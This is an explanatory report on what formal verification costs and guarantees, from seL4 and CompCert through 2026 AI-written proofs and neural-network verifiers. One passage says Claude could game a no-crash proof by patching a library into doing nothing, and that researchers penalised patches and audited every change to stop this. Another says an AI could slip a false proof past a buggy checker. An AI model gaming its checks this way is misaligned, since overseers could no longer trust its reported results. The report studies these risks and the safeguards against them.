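| Proving a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code | 2 |
| Modelling access rights and linking the model to the specification | 2 |

The total is about 31 person-years. The kernel and its main proof, without the last four items, took 22.7 person-years, or $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team reusing the tools and methods could build and verify a similar kernel in about eight person-years, which would cost $127 per line.

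The Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products. An industry rule of thumb puts the cost of certification at its second-highest level at $1,000 per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, says this would come to $8.7 million for seL4 and give less assurance than verification. At $362 per line, verifying seL4 cost about $3.1 million.

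A rule of thumb is weak evidence for a saving of that size, and the seL4 figure does not include the cost of obtaining a certificate. Most software is also never certified. A kernel like seL4 would take four person-years to write with no special assurance, according to an estimate from a standard cost model. The first verified kernel took nearly six times that effort, and a repeat would take twice that effort. Whether proof looks cheap therefore depends on whether the buyer would otherwise have paid for certification or for ordinary software.

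### How fast is seL4?

Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so developers usually measure its speed by the number of processor cycles it takes to deliver an empty message. The verified seL4 took 227 cycles, and OKL4, an unverified kernel from the same family, took 206 on the same hardware. The difference is 10%, or 40 billionths of a second on that processor. A version of seL4 with further improvements that the team had not yet proved correct took 188 cycles.

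The first fast route for messages took 224 cycles, but the proof showed that it mishandled some rare cases. Adding the missing checks raised the time to 259 cycles, and later improvements brought it down to 227.

seL4 did much worse on guaranteed response times. When a device needs attention, the kernel may first have to finish what it is doing. Klein and colleagues could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, although the longest delay they observed was 95. They estimated that seL4 could guarantee about 60 microseconds if it did not have to be verified, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial system. To achieve that, the kernel would have to pause partway through long operations, and the team would have to prove that each pause was safe. Many machines can tolerate half a millisecond, but some fast controllers cannot.

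### CompCert, a verified compiler

If a compiler makes a mistake, a proof about the source code may not hold for the program that runs. In 2023, thieves exploited a compiler flaw to steal from Curve.

*Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes how Leroy built CompCert, a C compiler, at the French research institute INRIA. The central theorem covers C programs that never do anything undefined, such as reading outside an array. If CompCert produces machine code from such a program, the machine code behaves exactly as the program prescribes. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem, so he had to show separately that CompCert was useful.

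Writing and verifying the CompCert compiler took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a language for writing programs and proofs. Of those lines, 14% define the compiler, 10% define the languages involved, and 76% are proof. By 2011, CompCert had grown to 50,000 lines and taken four person-years, according to *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011).

Leroy avoided some difficult proofs by checking a program's answers instead of verifying the program itself. For example, a compiler must choose which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, and two values needed at the same time must not share a slot. CompCert uses an unverified program to choose the slots. A small verified program then checks the choice, and compilation stops if the check fails. The gatekeeper separates searching from checking in the same way.

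CompCert took much less work than seL4, although both are good enough for industrial use. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) suggests two reasons. A compiler's correctness is easy to specify, because the output must mean the same as the input, whereas a kernel needs a long specification. A compiler also works in separate stages that researchers can verify one at a time, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

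Leroy compared CompCert with GCC 4.0.1, a widely used free compiler, on a set of small programs. GCC's higher optimisation levels are meant to produce faster code. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, but 7% slower than its level 1 code and 12% slower than its level 2 code. Leroy cautioned that the test set was too small for firm conclusions. The comparison also used a version of GCC from 2005. Others have since added optimisations to CompCert, including one in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination and loop-invariant code motion* (2021) that greatly speeds up some numerical programs.

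Some makers of safety-critical software switch optimisation off so that engineers can inspect the compiler's output by hand. A verified compiler could double the speed of their programs because it would let them use optimised code.

### Did the proof prevent bugs?

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this independently in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one output differed from the others, the compiler behind it probably had a bug.

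"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both free compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

At first, Csmith found bugs in CompCert too. Six were in a part that Leroy had not verified. In one of them, the compiler treated −1 as a large positive number and so got a comparison wrong. Two more failures occurred because the formal model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The unverified part and the processor model were both in the trusted base, which the proof does not check.

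Leroy responded by extending the proof to more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested with this result.

The raw bug counts are a poor comparison because the researchers concentrated on GCC and LLVM, which also attempt many more optimisations. The location of the bugs is better evidence. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, where optimisation takes place, but it found some in the middle stages of every other compiler.

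### Why larger systems cost so much more

In seL4, most of the work on the first stage of the proof went into invariants, which are facts that must remain true after every kernel operation. For example, an invariant might be that no two programs own the same piece of memory. Each operation could break any invariant, so the team had to consider every combination. A kernel with 20 operations and 30 invariants has 600 combinations, and doubling both numbers gives 2,400. Many of these are trivial, but new features tend to add both operations and invariants.

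Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found a similar pattern in real proofs. They analysed 15,018 results from the seL4 work and two other large projects. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved, including the definitions it relied on. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that effort rises in proportion to proof length, so doubling the size of a statement would roughly quadruple the work. All the proofs used Isabelle, so the relationship may differ with other proof software.

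The number of lines of code is a less reliable guide to the effort of verification, because the amount of proof per line varies widely. Figures collected by Fisher and colleagues imply 48 lines of proof per line of code for seL4, about 9 for a small hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine), and 100 for a security checker with 100 lines of code.

Even so, a rough calculation shows why nobody has verified a mainstream operating system. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code. At the lower seL4 rate of $127 per line, verifying it would cost about $5 billion and require 37,000 person-years of work. That would take 300 specialists more than 120 years. The real figures would probably be higher, because the rate comes from a far smaller program whose authors designed it for verification.

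Several projects failed at much smaller sizes. In the 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished only 20% of the proofs about its code. The simplifications needed for proof also made the kernel about ten times slower. Later, a German project set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor but gave up and verified a small, idealised one instead. seL4 and CompCert are therefore good evidence of what is possible, but not of what a typical attempt would achieve.

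### Why changes reopen the proof

A proof applies to one version of the code. The seL4 team checks all its proofs automatically after each change, and someone has to repair any that no longer work. Klein and colleagues reported how much labour some of these repairs took:

| Change | Time to design and write | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
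| New operation that combines existing ones | 1 day | About a week |
| Interrupts, memory tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not reported | About 1 year |

Adding reply permissions changed less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The existing proof assumed that the kernel created and deleted permissions only under careful controls. The new feature did both while passing a message, which broke many invariants. Some of the conditions needed to repair them turned out to be false, so the team had to revise the invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

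Proofs also have to be extended to cover new hardware. Phones with 64-bit Arm processors went on sale in 2013, but the company Proofcraft extended seL4's security proofs to those processors only recently, according to the seL4 Foundation's 2026 abstracts. The kernel can run on several processor cores, but researchers are still looking for a multicore design that is both fast and practical to verify.

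These delays are a serious handicap against a rival that improves every few months. A developer who waits a year for a repaired proof has to keep selling the old version in the meantime or release the new one without the proof. On the other hand, the seL4 team no longer spends time fixing bugs in verified code, and bug fixing is much of the work of maintaining ordinary software.

### What the HACMS attackers could not do

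A developer can limit the cost by verifying only the critical parts of a system and isolating the rest. The US defence research agency DARPA tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher and colleagues, who include two DARPA staff members, describe how the programme rebuilt the software of several vehicles and paid professional hackers to attack them.

The attackers first spent six weeks testing the original vehicles, with full access to the documents and source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one attack, they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

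The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the vehicle would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The attackers got another six weeks and the new source code. They were allowed to attack only by radio, and they failed to break in.

In the next phase, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry a pilot. seL4 kept the critical software separate from an ordinary Linux system that processed camera images. This time the attackers started with full control of the Linux system. They destroyed the camera software during a quadcopter flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Even after six weeks, they could not get out of the Linux system or disrupt the flight controls. The helicopter's safety pilot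 noticed no difference in how it handled.

HACMS later added a verified geofence, which overrides the other software when a vehicle is about to leave its permitted area. In the final demonstration, neither a camera delivered with malicious software nor a disloyal maintenance worker could send the helicopter outside that area. A developer could isolate an unverified AI controller in the same way. The backup controller in Damare and colleagues' microgrid similarly makes up for an unverified neural network.

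The results are impressive because the attackers had so much help. But the programme did not compare the vehicle with one that good engineers had rebuilt without proofs. Some of the improvement must have come from basic precautions that the original quadcopter lacked, such as checking who sent a command. The proofs also did not cover jamming, which could stop commands from reaching the vehicle.

### Who uses seL4 and CompCert?

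seL4 is free under an open-source licence. The Linux Foundation has hosted the seL4 Foundation, which coordinates its development, since 2020. Apple joined in April 2024, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has a seat on the board.

NIO is the clearest example of a company using seL4 in a mass-market product. In September 2024, it began mass production of the ONVO L60, a family car whose operating system is based on seL4. By September 2025, NIO had installed SkyOS, its wider family of operating systems, in cars from all three of its brands, according to ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025). NIO counts more than 600,000 vehicles with SkyOS, but that total includes cars running earlier versions without seL4, and the company has not said how many use the verified kernel.

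Other known products are more specialised. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists a voice system that air traffic controllers use to talk to pilots, an operating system for critical connected devices, and a tool for building secure systems from virtual machines. The Foundation also says that many other uses are secret. This is plausible for defence work but impossible to check.

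The list of trials is longer. Speakers at the seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference described work on satellites, military ground vehicles and a small robot that police officers can throw into a building. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 for ten years. ABB, which makes protection and control systems for power grids and transport, has evaluated seL4 for running safety-critical functions alongside other software. This use is close to the market ARIA originally had in mind, but an evaluation does not mean that ABB has adopted seL4.

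CompCert is free for research, and the German company AbsInt sells licences for commercial use. AbsInt also helps customers meet industry standards, including the main safety standard for car electronics. The engine maker MTU used CompCert for software that controls emergency generators at nuclear power plants, as Kästner and colleagues reported in 2018. Airbus researchers helped evaluate it for flight-control software, where certification rules already make development expensive.

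These deployments are tiny compared with those of the mainstream alternatives. Google said in 2021 that more than three billion active devices ran Android, which is built on Linux. GCC compiles most of the software in a typical Linux system. QNX, the commercial system with the faster guaranteed response, is in more than 275 million cars. Even if every NIO vehicle with SkyOS used seL4, seL4 would be in only about 0.2% as many vehicles as QNX.

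seL4's unverified relatives have also been far more successful. Heiser and Elphinstone report that kernels from the same L4 family run on billions of mobile devices. Apple uses a customised L4 kernel in the Secure Enclave, the part of its chips that protects sensitive data. Claburn reported in 2025 that a newer Apple kernel looked to one researcher more like seL4, but Apple has not confirmed this. If Apple did modify seL4, it would need to repair the proofs before the guarantees applied to its version.

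### Why don't more companies use them?

The billions of devices running L4 suggest that companies like small, fast kernels but rarely insist on a proof. Speed is not the main obstacle, at least for the best verified software, though results for less mature systems vary. In Fisher and colleagues' comparison, verified cryptographic code was as fast as the standard version, a verified file system ran at 80% of the speed of an unverified one, and a verified web browser took 24% longer to load pages. They argue that verified code is not inherently slow. Programmers speed up software by adding special cases, but each one needs its own proof, so researchers tend to stop when performance is good enough.

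Anyone can use seL4 without paying for its proof again, so the price of the proof doesn't fully explain seL4's limited use either. A kernel also needs drivers, file systems and applications to be useful. A company that chose Linux got all of these at once, but most of them still had to be built for seL4. The first release of a standard framework for seL4 device drivers came in April 2024, almost 15 years after the main proof.

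A company gains little from a proof if its customers will not pay for fewer failures. Fisher and colleagues note that software companies have not traditionally had to pay for the damage their bugs cause, and that being late to market can be worse for a company than having bugs. They expect full proofs to remain too expensive for products such as online entertainment unless regulators, insurers or courts demand them. AI that writes proofs could change their cost, but it would not make software companies pay for the damage caused by failures.

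Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of the seL4 company Kry10, puts more of the blame on the field. He thinks researchers promised too much, built tools that are painful to use, and stayed in the laboratory instead of supporting customers. A panel he chaired at the 2026 seL4 conference discussed a deadlock that better tools alone might not break: companies will not invest in mature verification tools without a market, the market will not grow until authorities require proof, and authorities will not require it until the tools are mature.

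## How far has AI cut the cost of proof?

AI has made proofs about ordinary software much cheaper to write. The best-documented case of 2026 cost a few dollars per line of code, compared with $362 for seL4. But people still have to decide what to prove and check the assumptions behind it, and AI has cut the cost of that work much less.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change the economics of formal verification, because a model can keep trying until the proof checker accepts its proof. In autumn 2026, two large projects applied this idea to software already in wide use.

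### Turning tests into proofs

In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 test programs, which exercise parts of 123 open-source libraries, never crash. Other developers had already written the tests for OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of random inputs. Each test is a fuzz harness, a short program that passes the random input to a library's functions. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

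1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that stop the program with an error if it accesses memory it shouldn't.
2. Other software joins the compiled program to mathematical models of the processor and of Linux. It then generates the statement to prove, which is roughly that the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 MB.
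3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, the language formerly called Coq, and Rocq's checker examines it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The last step lets Claude cheat by patching the library so that it does nothing, since it would then never crash. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change.

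The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, as the Russian-language news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) lists 15 authors, so the project also involved a sizable human team.

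Claude found hundreds of bugs in the process. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured files. Others appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, and fuzzing is unlikely to test inputs that large.

Some of the proofs show more than that a program won't crash. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter matches a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and the standard one, and the results matched 99.95% of the time. OpenNET attributes the mismatches to known edge cases.

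The main guarantee is limited to crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions (checks that programmers write into their own code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A library could return the wrong answer every time and still pass, unless the test harness checked the answer. The proofs also don't cover programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program is running, or faulty hardware.

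### A correct proof about a faulty library

Lim and colleagues raise the stronger objection that a harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order.

Their example is a small library that reads a stream of data in pieces. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it without ever crashing. But the library mistakenly limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length that is left. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct, but anyone who relies on it to use the library normally is still at risk.

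They wrote the example to make a point, so it doesn't establish how often real libraries have such bugs. They propose a harness that can turn its input into any legal sequence of calls to the library, so that a proof about the harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries but left the proofs as a challenge for others, because the prover must reason about call sequences of any length.

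### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind proved much stronger properties of a smaller piece of software. In November, it used a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code to verify part of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Cryptographers had already studied the design of Signal's protocol closely, but a programming mistake can make even a well-designed protocol insecure.

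EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes researchers' work on a small command-line program that uses libsignal, Signal's reference code, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. They worked with the version compiled for 64-bit Arm processors, the type found in most phones, so a compiler error would show up in the proof.

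The theorems depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted text, which define the security properties and the effect of each processor instruction. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove that the compiled program has those properties, which Lean's checker then examined. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower count of over three million lines for the core cryptographic protections. The work took four weeks.

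Against attackers with ordinary computers, the proofs cover four properties:

- Outsiders cannot read the messages.
- Outsiders cannot forge them.
- A thief who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- A conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

All of this assumes that the underlying ciphers are as strong as cryptographers believe. Against a future quantum computer, the researchers proved only that the opening key exchange stays secret. That proof is symbolic, meaning it treats encryption as unbreakable without the key.

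The proof doesn't cover the rest of libsignal or the code that generates keys. Omitting key generation is a significant gap, because an attacker who can guess the keys can bypass the other protections. The agents also flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review.

Google DeepMind checked that its theorems could catch real mistakes. The team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each bug violated a security theorem. Two bugs are a small sample, but these proofs are good evidence that the theorems are not trivially true. The October project had a similar safeguard, since its method exposed hundreds of bugs that nobody had planted.

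### What does a line of verified code cost now?

The clearest figure comes from Microsoft. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of a few dollars per line to verify 16,700 lines of Rust code for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Some of that code is in use and some is experimental. At $3 a line, the total would be about $50,000, which would not pay for the experts who built the tools and reviewed the specifications, so the figure presumably covers only the AI's work.

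They first copied each published cryptographic standard into Lean, as close to line by line as possible, and ran the copy on official test cases. Software then translated the Rust code into Lean, and AI agents proved that the translation met the standard. Early in the project, one component of one algorithm took about six months. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review.

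The computing cost of the October project is harder to estimate, but another proof gives a rough guide. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. That is roughly 460 tokens per line, including failed attempts. At that rate, a 600,000-line proof would need about 280 million tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, it would cost about $7,000, and all 180 million lines would cost about $2.1 million. These estimates exclude the text the model had to read, which could add a lot to the cost.

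| | seL4 | SymCrypt | Typical fuzz harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the proofs | People | Mostly AI agents | Claude |
| Formal text per unit of code | 23 lines per line of C | 14 lines per line of Rust | 33 lines per machine instruction |
| Cost | $362 per line, or $127 for a repeat | A few dollars per line | Perhaps $0.40 per instruction |
| What the proof establishes | The kernel meets its full specification | The code meets published standards | The program does not crash in one pattern of use |

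The seL4 ratio comes from *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), which reports 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Fisher and colleagues' higher ratio of 48 presumably includes later proofs.

If "a few dollars" means $3, verifying SymCrypt cost about 1/120 as much per line as verifying seL4, or 1/40 as much as repeating the seL4 work would have cost. The true saving could be much smaller, because the seL4 figures include skilled labour, which the SymCrypt figure probably leaves out. Cryptographic code is also well suited to verification, because it mostly computes an answer from its input and official standards define the right answer. A kernel, by contrast, has to keep track of many programs that share the same memory. Rust helps too, because it rules out many memory errors that the seL4 team had to exclude by proof.

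Two other projects allow a comparison of time. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel took six weeks to produce a version of Leroy's verified compiler. Leroy spent about three person-years on the original, but he had to invent the proof, which the agents could then translate. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the Lean language, reported that AI helped produce 39,000 lines of verified work for a safety checker for Move, a language for cryptocurrency software. This took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That four- or fivefold time saving is far less than 40-fold, and probably closer to what a team should expect when people stay heavily involved.

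Agents also reduce the cost of keeping a proof up to date, which was one of the worst drawbacks of hand-verified software. Ho and colleagues write that AI relieves much of the tedium of repairing proofs as code and tools change, although they did not try to measure the saving. In the October project, each patch led to a new theorem and proof without human rewriting. If AI prices keep falling as fast as Roodman found, then a year from now the $7,000 proof will cost about $540. The price cuts that help general-purpose AI compete with verified systems therefore also make verification cheaper.

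### How often can AI verify a program from scratch?

Both autumn projects began with working code and a clear idea of what to prove. In VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark, an AI system gets neither. It starts from a programming problem in ordinary language and has to produce a verified Rust program. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 5.51% of the time on the benchmark's 687 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising job-interview questions. Claude Opus 4.7 managed 1.88% with one attempt per problem. The paper's own system, in which several agents based on the same Claude model divide the work, succeeded in 7.79% of attempts. The systems had different budgets and chances to correct themselves, so the ranking is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, which may well score higher.

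Writing a specification for a small program is already fairly easy for AI. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of problems that require verified code in Lean. Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems. The VeriContest scores are much lower, partly because the specification, the program and the proof must all be right in a single attempt.

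High scores can also be misleading. Vempaty and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to solve 164 short Python tasks by first writing each program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the output should be, so the verifier had little to check except that the program was well formed and would finish. Another 1.9% referred to a condition in a separate specification, and 3.4% had conditions written directly in the program, some of which may have been good.

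Adding a weak specification does not solve the problem. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes the verifier. Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any program without a link to a specification, yet 11% to 15% of the programs it verified failed hidden tests.

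Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification in general, but complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A buyer comparing two verified products would need to read both specifications to know which one offers more.

### A proof can shrink 200-fold

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Claude did much of the work. Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, less than half a percent as long as the original. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the shorter version with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

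The length of an AI's first proof is therefore a poor guide to how much proof a theorem needs. The 600,000-line software proofs may also contain a lot of padding, although a proof about machine code has to account for every instruction. Shorter proofs would be easier to store, check and repair.

Checking a very large proof is still much easier than finding it. Lean's community certified the 17-million-line version the day after its release. But size does cause problems. Anthropic says Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of the unproved theorems and stored statements and proofs in separate files so that Lean could process them faster.

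Nobody reads millions of lines of proof, so people rely on the checker to catch errors. A bug in the checker could let a false proof through, and an AI that makes millions of attempts might find that bug by chance. The Lean project recommends running independent checkers, because a disagreement between them can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone.

These theorems were easier to specify than most software, because each takes only a few lines to state and mathematicians had long agreed on the wording. A program confirmed that Claude had proved exactly the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean's main mathematical library. Google DeepMind, by contrast, needed 26,000 lines to state its theorems about Signal.

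### Deciding what to prove

People have to trust those 26,000 lines, which are three times as long as the seL4 kernel. If an expert could check 100 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, compared with the four weeks the agents took to write the proof. Later projects can reuse the part that describes Arm processors, but they will need their own definitions of what the software should do.

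*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that turning people's intentions into specifications is now the central difficulty. Suppose someone asks an AI to remove the duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that appears more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. An AI could write a program for either reading and prove it correct, but only the person who asked knows which reading is right.

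Software can still help test a specification. Lahiri describes two measures that use examples with known answers. A specification is sound if it accepts the right answers, and complete if it rejects wrong ones. To estimate completeness, a program alters each right answer and counts how many altered versions the specification rejects.

This can catch mistakes that experts miss. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the output to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't also require every shared element to be in the output. The method is itself a form of testing, since it only finds errors that the examples and alterations happen to expose.

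Another approach is to ask the user better questions. TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri describes, generates several possible programs, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The tasks were small, and a few questions would not settle what a hospital wants from an automated scheduler. Still, the result suggests that AI can help people use their time more productively even where it cannot replace their judgement.

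Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in those things, but the projects above support their view. For example, Lim and colleagues' faulty library had a correct proof of the wrong statement.

### Modelling the surroundings

A proof about software also needs a model of everything the software runs on. Ho and colleagues assume that the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and their own descriptions of some specialised processor instructions are correct. Their proofs do not cover secrets that leak through the time a calculation takes, so SymCrypt's developers test for those separately.

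Modelling even one well-known program is a big job. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, and in practice the language is whatever CPython, the standard program for running it, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents rewrite CPython's functions in Lean. The agents tested each Lean version against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved properties of it, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November, they had 613,318 lines of Lean covering 16% of CPython. At that rate, the whole program would take about 3.8 million lines. The work also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

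The agents could work this way because they had the source code and could run CPython as often as they liked. An AI system that acts in the world needs a model of something much harder to test. Engineers modeling a power grid cannot cause tens of thousands of blackouts to test their model, and the conditions that matter most are the rarest in their records. If the controller contains a neural network, someone also has to prove that the network's outputs stay within limits, which is a different problem from verifying ordinary code.

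In the seL4 project, writing the specification and formal design took only 0.5 of 22.7 person-years, so AI can take over most of the work that proof required. But in HASH's work on drug supply chains, the main obstacles were missing data and unwritten knowledge, which easier proofs do little to remove.

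## How much performance does a proven bound cost an AI system?

How much performance an AI system loses to a proven bound depends mainly on what the proof covers. Neural networks are much harder to prove things about than ordinary code, because their behaviour comes from numbers set by training rather than rules written by programmers. Image classifiers built so that a verifier can prove them robust lose about 10 to 40 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. A network with a run-time checker can keep nearly all of its performance if the checker rarely has to intervene. Both approaches need a specification, and nobody has one for much of the work that frontier models do.

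### Bounding a network from the inside

A typical artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Two such neurons can compute the absolute value of a number x. The first outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification is that the network's output never exceeds 1.5.

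The simplest method of proof, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each neuron's output in turn. If two neurons each output between 0 and 1 but are never active together, their sum is at most 1. The method ignores this relationship and gives an upper bound of 2, so it can't prove that the sum stays below 2.

A verifier can recover that fact by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. The same holds for the second neuron if x is positive. Alternatively, the verifier can bound each neuron's output from above with a straight line. Over this range, the first neuron's output is never more than (x + 1)/2 and the second's is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves a limit of exactly 1.

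The best verifiers use lines first and split only where the lines are too loose. Splitting gets slow because each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons could produce about 10^15 cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every network. Developers of verifiers for large networks therefore usually accept that their tools will sometimes fail to prove things that are true.

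### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The time limit averaged about 140 seconds per problem.

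The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | The drone settles at its target |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The system never leaves the safe region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable turn advice |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not alter its label |
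| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | The predicted settings nearly satisfy the grid's limits |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to an image do not alter its label |

The last row makes verification look more scalable than it is. The competition set only 18 problems for VGG-16, and some of them allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers are closer in design to today's frontier models, but their developers had to shrink them to two or three layers.

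The power-flow problems are the most relevant to a grid controller. The network predicts how to run the generators for a given pattern of demand, and the verifier checks the worst violation of limits on line flows, voltages and generator output. The demand changes in the test do not exactly match physical laws, so even a proof would not be a guarantee about a real grid.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether tiny changes in the numbers that represent a text could alter the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. For one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples as unaffected. For this result, the researchers doubled the method's error estimate because a smaller safety factor had let some false results through. They chose the safety factor by experiment, so the result is strong evidence rather than a proof.

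Verifiers have bugs too. In the competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave only one. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. AI may make verifiers easier to build. A two-person team using Claude Code built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and it settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner.

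### Ordinary and certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier proves a network will classify correctly after any change up to a stated size. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to have high certified accuracy. Each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 255, and the change can affect every value at once.

| Image set | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
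|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 levels | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% |

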